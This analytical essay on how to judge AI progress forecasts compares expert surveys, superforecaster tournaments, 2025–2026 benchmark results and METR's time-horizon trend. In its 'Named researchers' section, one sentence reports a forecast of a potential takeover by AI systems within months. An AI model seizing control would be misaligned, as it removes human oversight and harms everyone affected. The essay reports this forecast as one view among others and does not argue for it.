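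Grace and colleagues don't know why the questions about tasks and occupations produced different dates. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and name one that would be among the last to be automated. An earlier version of the paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) also suggested that people may have pictured physical work only when they thought about occupations, or answered about adoption despite the instructions. Any of these could explain part of the gap, but none would help a critic decide which date to score the public against.

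Answers to each question also depended on its format. The researchers randomly assigned some respondents to name the year by which an achievement would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, and others to give its probability by fixed future dates. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. In Adamczewski's tables of the raw answers, the median respondent in the first group gave a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent in the second gave 30% within 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

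If a layperson had said in 2023 that there was a 50% chance of such machines by 2080, that estimate would have been 33 years too late judged by experts' answers to the question about tasks, and 36 years too early judged by their answers to the question about occupations. Adamczewski combined the two questions and took the median instead of the average, which gave 2073 and would have made the layperson nearly right. He had very low confidence that the median was the better choice, and advised against reducing the results to a single year. His preferred summary gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This summary still doesn't show how widely experts disagreed. The middle half of them gave probabilities for 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%.

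AI Impacts accepts that experts' predictions vary inconsistently with the wording of the question and should be treated only as rough estimates. It deserves credit for testing more than one wording, since a survey with one version of each question would have produced a single date and hidden the inconsistency. LEAP's detailed definitions leave less room for misreading, but they can't show how much its AGI date would change if respondents were asked for the probability of AGI by 2050 instead of the year.

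### Named researchers in late 2026

Individual forecasts from late 2026 vary even more, and some are much earlier than LEAP's. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, changed its dates on 10 November after the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of AI progress was about twice its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean AI that a company would give up its entire human research staff to keep. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

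*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months. It also has a section on the many sceptics. Ege Erdil, another researcher, was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

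| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
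| AI Impacts respondents | October 2023 | Machines can do every task | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts respondents | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 50% chance by 2116 |

Some of this spread comes from the definitions. Full automation may include physical work, which LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out, and the panel would take time to agree that AGI existed. The forecasts were also made at different times, with LEAP's experts answering about six months before the METR estimate. But definitions can't explain all of the spread. LEAP's AGI is roughly the same as the AI Futures Project's white-collar AI, yet the AI Futures Project gives it around even odds before 2028, while LEAP's median expert gives it a one-in-four chance by 2039, even assuming that it comes this century.

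### A novice facing two experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers how a novice who can't judge a subject directly might choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, credentials and other experts' appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

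Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice because they often rest on premises that only specialists can check. A novice can still notice indirect signs, such as one expert repeatedly answering the other's objections while the other has no reply, but this may only show who is better at debating. A past forecast by the AI Futures Project is a different kind of sign. Three months before the METR estimate, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the AI-driven speed-up that the group now infers. Lifland and colleagues report this themselves and discuss what went wrong, without reaching firm conclusions. Their openness is evidence of honesty, but a miss that large is also a reason to doubt the next date they predict.

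Goldman shows that counting additional experts may add no evidence. Another expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert is more likely to endorse the claim when it is true than when it is false. Suppose a colleague would endorse a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 40% of the time. The colleague's agreement then doubles the odds that the claim is true. Agreement from a devoted follower who would endorse the claim either way leaves the odds unchanged. Lifland and colleagues agree about 2027, but they work together and cite the same METR report as their biggest reason, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of experts working independently.

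A head count can also be misleading if one side is less likely to answer the survey. LEAP's recruiting lists held 4,013 names, and 280 of them (about 7%) completed at least one survey. Of those who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and their main conclusions didn't change. This is reassuring, but lab employees who agree to fill in monthly surveys may not think like those who refuse.

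AI Impacts gives a longer defence of its 2023 survey. About 95% of the people who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit in annoyance at the questions. Respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of superhuman AI gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else. That is good evidence that worried researchers didn't inflate the risk figure, though it doesn't settle whether the forecast dates are biased. The known bias probably made those dates somewhat later than a representative survey would have found, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than the rest.

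Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert and concludes that each has weaknesses and that none of their forecasts seems especially reliable.

The choice of experts matters for views on AI's effects as well. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of AI practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of the experts in a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025. LEAP's figure for experts, 57.5%, is close to Pew's. But 42% of LEAP's public respondents expected a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years, while 17% of the public in Pew's survey was favourable. The gap between the public and the experts is therefore about 16 points in LEAP and 39 in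 Pew, and nearly all of the difference comes from who answered as "the public", how the researchers worded the question and when they asked it.

The usual complaint about experts who work for AI companies is that they have a financial interest. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Anthropic staff alongside US adults. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Staff overrating their employer's product could explain these gaps, but so could their working with better models in jobs that AI does unusually well, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. The groups do seem to reason alike about consequences, since in both, people who expected AI to do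 more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

Some evidence suggests that self-interest isn't the whole explanation. In LEAP's first waves, only 32 of 408 comparisons between its four professions showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Industry experts as a group were not noticeably more bullish than economists. But only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies, too few to reveal much about the people with the most at stake. In interviews with 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the labs.

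The people who run the surveys also have funders. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please anyone because money for this work has been easy to find. It adds that much of the money goes to paying respondents so that the sample is less biased, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias and then reintroduce it as a favour. This is a fair answer to the charge of deliberate slanting, but a weaker one to the worry that researchers and funders who already share an outlook will find the same questions worth asking.

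Track records, Goldman's last kind of evidence, can avoid much of this problem. A novice can't check an astronomer's calculations but can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. In the same way, anybody can eventually check a forecast that only a specialist could assess when it was made. Some forecasts about AI can now be checked, and Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had underestimated the pace of progress, though by less than superforecasters or the public had.

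## Whose forecasts have come true

Todd's conclusion is based on about 18 months of forecasts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides an older record. Its superforecasters and specialists made their forecasts between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and these covered subjects including AI, climate technology and nuclear weapons.

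### The 2022 tournament

The participants had given low probabilities to the AI results that occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which calls the specialists "domain experts".

| What happened | Domain experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
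| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice academic questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Forecasters can be unlucky, so it matters how unlikely the four results were together. They weren't independent, because better language models helped with all of them. If they had been, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' probabilities and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. Allowing for any dependence, the chance of all four can be at most the lowest of the four probabilities, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The experts could plausibly have been unlucky, but that is harder to believe of the superforecasters.

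But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts' better record on AI could reflect knowledge of the field, or specialists may tend to expect a lot of progress in whatever they work on, which happened to be right for AI.

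The tournament's comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. They would have done much better on short-run questions as a whole by copying the experts or the superforecasters, but they would also have copied those groups' low forecasts for AI.

### Forecasts for 2025

A group with a stronger interest in AI forecast benchmark results more accurately. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people what AI would achieve by 31 December 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, published the results for the 421 respondents. Most had heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030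 machines would be able to do every task better than people.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
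| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and during it OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored about 24%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) compared answers from before and after the announcement. The median forecast from before it was for a score at the end of 2025 that o3 beat before the end of 2024. The overall median came out almost exactly right because many people answered after seeing o3's score.

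The large miss on Cybench is partly excusable because the organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that a US government evaluation had already measured 45%. Epoch AI suggests that the miss also arose because some respondents reasoned from how hard the tasks sounded instead of continuing the trend, and because many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in hacking.

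Respondents did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (the current rate of sales, scaled up to a year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The organisers had again supplied an old baseline, $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The forecast was 3.4 times the baseline supplied, and the same growth from the correct baseline would have given about $22 billion, so the old baseline explains less than half of the miss. But respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

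They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, for a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. In May 2025, however, Binksmith and colleagues had said they couldn't resolve the weapons question because OpenAI had changed its rating system. Without that question, the score improves to 0.14. With so few questions, the decision to count or exclude one can determine whether the forecasters look skilled.

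### LEAP's early results

LEAP's first experts answered in the summer of 2025, when the best FrontierMath score was around 19%. The benchmark has hundreds of unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert predicted a top score of 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. According to Todd, AI reached 94% by September 2026.

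The question is about the highest score achieved, which can't go down, so both medians are already too low. LEAP's scoring rule penalizes a median forecast in proportion to its error. For any final score from 94% to 100%, the public's penalty will be at least twice the experts'. So the expert median was a useful stand-in here despite being biased, and anyone who scored the public against it in 2025 would have reached the right conclusion.

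LEAP's forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon fell behind even faster. This horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months to go. Todd had predicted 6 hours by the end of the year and in October thought this was on track.

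Superforecasters were far more sceptical than AI experts in 2022, but on this question they were slightly ahead of the experts. They also expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did and nine years earlier than the public. So it would be a mistake to always adjust superforecasters' AI forecasts toward faster progress, or to assume that experts will always be closer.

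### Scoring the Millennium Prize forecast

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by 2025. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve another or substantially help solve it. Experts gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

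On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that helps describe how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checkers.

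The event happened, so the outcome is 1. The penalty for the 10% forecast is:

(1 − 0.10)² = 0.81

A 50% forecast would have received a penalty of 0.25. If the true chance had been 10%, a 10% forecast would have had an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

One bad score doesn't prove that the forecast was unreasonable, but it is some evidence that it was. Someone who thought an event's true chance was equally likely to be 10% or 50% should favour 50% by five to one after the event happens.

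The proof also settles the forecasts for 2030 and 2040, with penalties of 0.64 and 0.16. These shouldn't count as additional evidence, because one event decided all three forecasts. OpenAI had already solved a different Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September. Williams reports that superforecasters in a later LEAP wave gave a 10% chance that yet another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. That forecast also scores 0.81.

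The experts' reasons help explain the miss. Many who gave low probabilities pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. If that rate of 0.04 a year had continued, the chance of another solution, by anyone, would have been about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The median expert's forecasts were almost the same, at 10% and 20%, so they allowed for little speed-up from AI. Those who gave high probabilities often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Sceptics tended to ignore the statement or dismiss it as corporate talk. Another company was the first to solve one, but the optimists were right to take the claim seriously.

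The question's wording may explain part of the miss. Many low forecasters thought 2027 was almost impossible because the Clay Institute waits at least two years before awarding a prize. The question was about solving a problem, so they were partly forecasting the wrong event. Others worried about what "substantially assist" meant, and one said that the criteria required a contribution that was probably impossible without AI. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Mathematicians are also reading a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it holds up, a strict judge could argue that the Riemann hypothesis didn't need AI. But the question asked about any of the problems, and it would be unreasonable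 to conclude from this that the low forecasts were right.

The public gave much the same probabilities as the experts, so the 0.81 penalty doesn't show which group to trust, but scoring does help distinguish between individual forecasters. A quarter of the experts had given at least a 50% chance by 2030, for a penalty of 0.25 or less, while another quarter had given 10% or less, for a penalty of at least 0.81.

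### Too slow and too bold

Most of these results support Todd's view that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of AI progress. The main exception he found was company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium problem was about 2054.

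The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to show the reverse. Of its 11 predictions, five had settled by 4 September 2026, and four of those were wrong:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that it would outperform radiologists within five years.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
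- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The fifth forecast, which came true, was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The tournament's participants had given this a 2.3% or 8.6% chance. The Ledger's success for bold forecasting is therefore the same Olympiad result as the tournament's failure of cautious forecasting.

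The two verdicts are compatible, because the Ledger aims to collect the "loudest" public predictions, while Todd mostly looked at what typical members of each group expected. Suppose a hundred people predict when AI will pass some test. Their median answer is 2030, the boldest says 2025, and AI passes in 2027. A critic who scores the median will say that people underrated AI, and one who scores the boldest prediction will say that they overrated it. Predictions attract attention partly because they are extreme, so a collection of loud ones will contain many misses even when most people underestimate AI.

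Deadlines widen the difference. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Most such predictions fail if they are graded as hit or miss, but many are closer than a sceptic's guess of twenty years if they are graded by how late they were. The choice of evidence also matters. Hinton's claim was about whether AI or radiologists were better at the job, but the Ledger graded it on whether AI had displaced radiologists, whose number grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth refutes his advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't measure how well the software reads scans.

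Todd's selection leans the other way, because early tallies favour people who expected a lot from AI. FrontierMath scores have already passed forecasts for 2030, which shows those forecasts were too low, but nobody can yet show that a forecast for 2030 was too high. The predictions he credits also fall outside the Ledger's five settled cases. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, correctly predicted the rapid progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

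The size of some misses also depends on which date the forecast was for. Todd says he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, which would be at least 62 points too low. But LEAP's published question covered 1 January 2026, 2028 and 2031. If his 32% was for 1 January 2026, when the score was around 40%, he missed by about eight points.

Forecasts of workplace use have a similar problem. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. But anyone who answered 4% by relying on LEAP's outdated 2% baseline expected use to double. Use grew by about 40% from the corrected baseline of 4.1%, so these forecasters may have overestimated growth even though their forecast was too low.

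A forecast can be too slow on one measure and too fast overall. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by then. Yet Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

A member of the public who dismissed Musk's prediction and also expected FrontierMath scores of 50% in 2030 was right about the first and wrong about the second. Labelling that person a sceptic and then marking scepticism as right or wrong hides which forecast was correct.

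### What caution got right

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says there hasn't been one. The forecast was right, but it doesn't help much in choosing between forecasters, because nearly all of them agreed. It is also little help in predicting 2030, because someone who thought AI was useless and someone who expected powerful AI to spread slowly would both have got it right.

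The case of the radiologists is another example, as is that of the AI Digest respondents who expected job losses to cause a surge of public concern. In each case, people who expected the world to change quickly in response to AI were wrong, even where they were right about the technology.

The 2022 tournament offers more general support for caution. The researchers compared its participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual participants didn't beat either. Many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat the trend algorithm.

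Predicting that nothing will change is therefore a good default for questions about possible wars and disasters, but a terrible one for questions about AI benchmarks. People who recommend caution or boldness as a general policy are mostly generalizing from the kind of question they have in mind.

### Whether a record carries over

The tournament's organisers hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run risk to believe. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion with prizes for persuasion barely changed either group's views. The resolved questions haven't settled the disagreement, because the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were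 all close to zero.

That result may mean that skill at short-run questions doesn't transfer to questions about the end of the century. Or the skill may transfer, but 38 questions, few of them about AI, are too weak a test to show it. Either way, neither worried experts nor relaxed superforecasters can cite the tournament as proof that their judgement about extinction is better.

The AI Digest survey found something similar over a shorter range. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 forecast the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points to a reason in the disagreement between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose estimates of when AI will transform the economy have differed by decades. Much of their disagreement is about how much can be inferred from benchmarks, rather than how fast scores will rise. If two people predict the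 same scores, the actual scores can't show which of them is right about the longer term.

General forecasting accuracy didn't help with the Millennium Prize question either. Murphy and colleagues had earlier accuracy scores for some of LEAP's public respondents, and the less accurate forecasters tended to expect faster progress, which turned out to be closer to what happened. The relationship was weak and this is only one event, so it doesn't justify seeking out bad forecasters. Still, we shouldn't assume that a good record on politics or economics carries over to a field that is changing unusually fast.

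A forecasting record can support a correction to new forecasts on questions of the same kind. By late 2026, median forecasts from experts and superforecasters had been too low for several years running on AI's mathematical ability and on many benchmarks. A layperson who sees a new median forecast for next year's score therefore has reason to go somewhat higher. The same record gives much less reason to raise a forecast of driverless taxi trips, where city-by-city regulation matters as much as ability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expected driverless cars to take over most trips eventually, but to account for less than 7% of trips by 2027.

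The correction also needs a limit, because forecasters learn from their mistakes. Todd attributes his early errors partly to misreading how benchmark scores grow, and says his forecasts improved after he corrected this at the end of 2025. The only forecast he now thinks may prove too high is that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026. If it does prove too high, raising it further to correct for his earlier underestimates would have made it less accurate.

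## Benchmark trends and their extrapolation

Anyone who distrusts forecasters can instead extrapolate the measured trend, a method that did about as well as the 2022 tournament's combined forecast. In arguments about AI, the trend people cite most often is METR's time horizon.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR begins by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and timing them on tasks. It gives them the same instructions as the AI systems and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that about four people usually attempt each task. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable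 timings and relied on an expert's estimate. *BRIDGE* (2026) points out that timing people requires a new study for each benchmark, which may be why few other trends use human time.

AI systems then attempt the same tasks, several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to each system's results. METR (2026) published the formula in a March note on its modelling assumptions, and it simplifies to:

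*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance that the system completes a task, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the system's 50% time horizon, and *β* controls how quickly this chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. A system with a one-hour horizon and a *β* of 1 has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task.

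The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system also does not have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running a system again on a task it failed will therefore often produce another failure.

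Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading systems against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step upwards multiplies the horizon by the same amount, the points lie close to a straight line. That means exponential growth:

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ · 2^(*t*/*d*)

*H*₀ is the horizon at the start, *t* is now the number of months since then, and *d* is the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. As Nguyen and Fithian note, METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the exponential growth is a finding and not an assumption of the method.

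### Twenty months on

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon in March 2025, at about one hour. The formula's projection for November 2026, 20 months later, depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 months | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.9 | 7 hours |
| 4 months | 5.0 | 32 hours |
| 3.6 months | 5.6 | 47 hours |

In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. Taken at face value, growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months. The seven-month trend underestimated the horizon by a factor of almost four, so people who trusted the best-known extrapolation of 2025 underestimated progress, as the experts did.

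But the 27 hours comes from a new and harder set of tasks, while the one hour comes from an older set. Calculating back from 27 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months gives the best model of March 2025 a horizon of about 34 minutes, not one hour. Either average growth was slower than that, or the new tasks are harder for AI systems than old ones that take people equally long. In the second case, the comparison understates progress since 2025. Running the same models on both sets would help distinguish the two explanations.

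METR (2026) did this for an earlier change of tasks, when it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. If the latest change moved results by 55% in either direction, the comparable figure for November 2026 could be from 17 to 42 hours, and the implied doubling time from 3.7 to 4.9 months.

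The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's confidence interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran from 32 to 106 minutes. With a four-month doubling time, that range would give projections from 17 to 57 hours. The evidence is strong enough to reject a seven-month doubling time for this period, but comparing the two endpoints can't distinguish four months from 3.6.

### Choosing the period

METR's January update gave three doubling times, each fitted to a different set of models. The best model at that point, Claude Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025 and had a horizon of 5.3 hours. Each doubling time implies a different horizon a year later.

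| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Implied horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

A trend fitted to recent models adjusts faster when the pace changes, but it uses fewer points, so one unusually strong release can shift it substantially. Here the measured 27 hours fell between the two slower projections, although the new tasks make this a rough comparison. Using only the latest data would have forecast poorly in January 2026, as using all the data did in March 2025. Someone who scores the public against "the trend" should therefore report results for trends fitted to more than one period.

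*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast set above the long-run trend. The trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought growth might have sped up and raised the January forecast to 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a result between about 15 and 40.

### Linear or logarithmic

On a linear scale, the same points form a line that is nearly flat for years and then rises steeply. The choice of scale matters most when someone extrapolates the trend. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, in another 20 months it will grow from 27 hours to about 1,270 hours, which is more than seven months of full-time work. If it instead gains the same number of hours as in the last 20 months, it will reach 53 hours.

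METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. That is a good reason to prefer the exponential for the near future, but it doesn't rule out a later slowdown, because the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential. METR found no slowing from which to estimate a ceiling, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of it.

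Equal steps on the logarithmic scale may also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for 26 AI systems and compared that difficulty with how long the task took people. Difficulty was generally higher for tasks that took people longer, but it hardly changed between two minutes and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why much longer tasks should follow the pattern of shorter ones.

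Their reanalysis still supports the overall trend. When they plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into human time, the result was almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. The growth in ability therefore doesn't depend on the conversion to minutes or hours, which may be inexact.

### 50% or 80% success

From the curve above, the 80% time horizon is:

*h* · (1/4)^(1/*β*)

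The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when *β* is 1, and about a tenth when *β* is 0.6. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%. So the 50% horizon grew 13-fold while the 80% horizon grew less than fourfold.

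METR's note suggests that part of this gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from the curve METR fits. AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those failures make the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. For recent models, other reasonable curves reduced the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The 80% horizon rose from 20 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to just over three hours for the Mythos preview in May 2026, which implies a doubling every four to five months, much like the trend at 50%.

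A 50% success rate is a fair test of the claim that AI can sometimes do a day's programming, but even 80% is too lenient for the claim that AI can do the work without somebody checking. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort it.

### When a benchmark is saturated

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems can do nearly everything in it. Scores then level off whether or not AI is still improving. After a score of 94% on FrontierMath, for example, future systems can gain at most six points. Time horizons have no fixed maximum, but the best systems eventually can do nearly all the tasks used to measure them.

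METR (2026) reported in February that even its enlarged task set was nearly saturated. Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR tested the sensitivity of the central estimate, 12 hours, by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed. Although this improved the model's record, its estimated horizon fell to nine hours because the curve became steeper. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

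The longest tasks have the least reliable human completion times. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. When times are noisy, the longest ones are more likely to be overestimates, which would make the best models' horizons too long. METR's rough correction for this noise lowered 50% horizons at the frontier by about 30%, but the right reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

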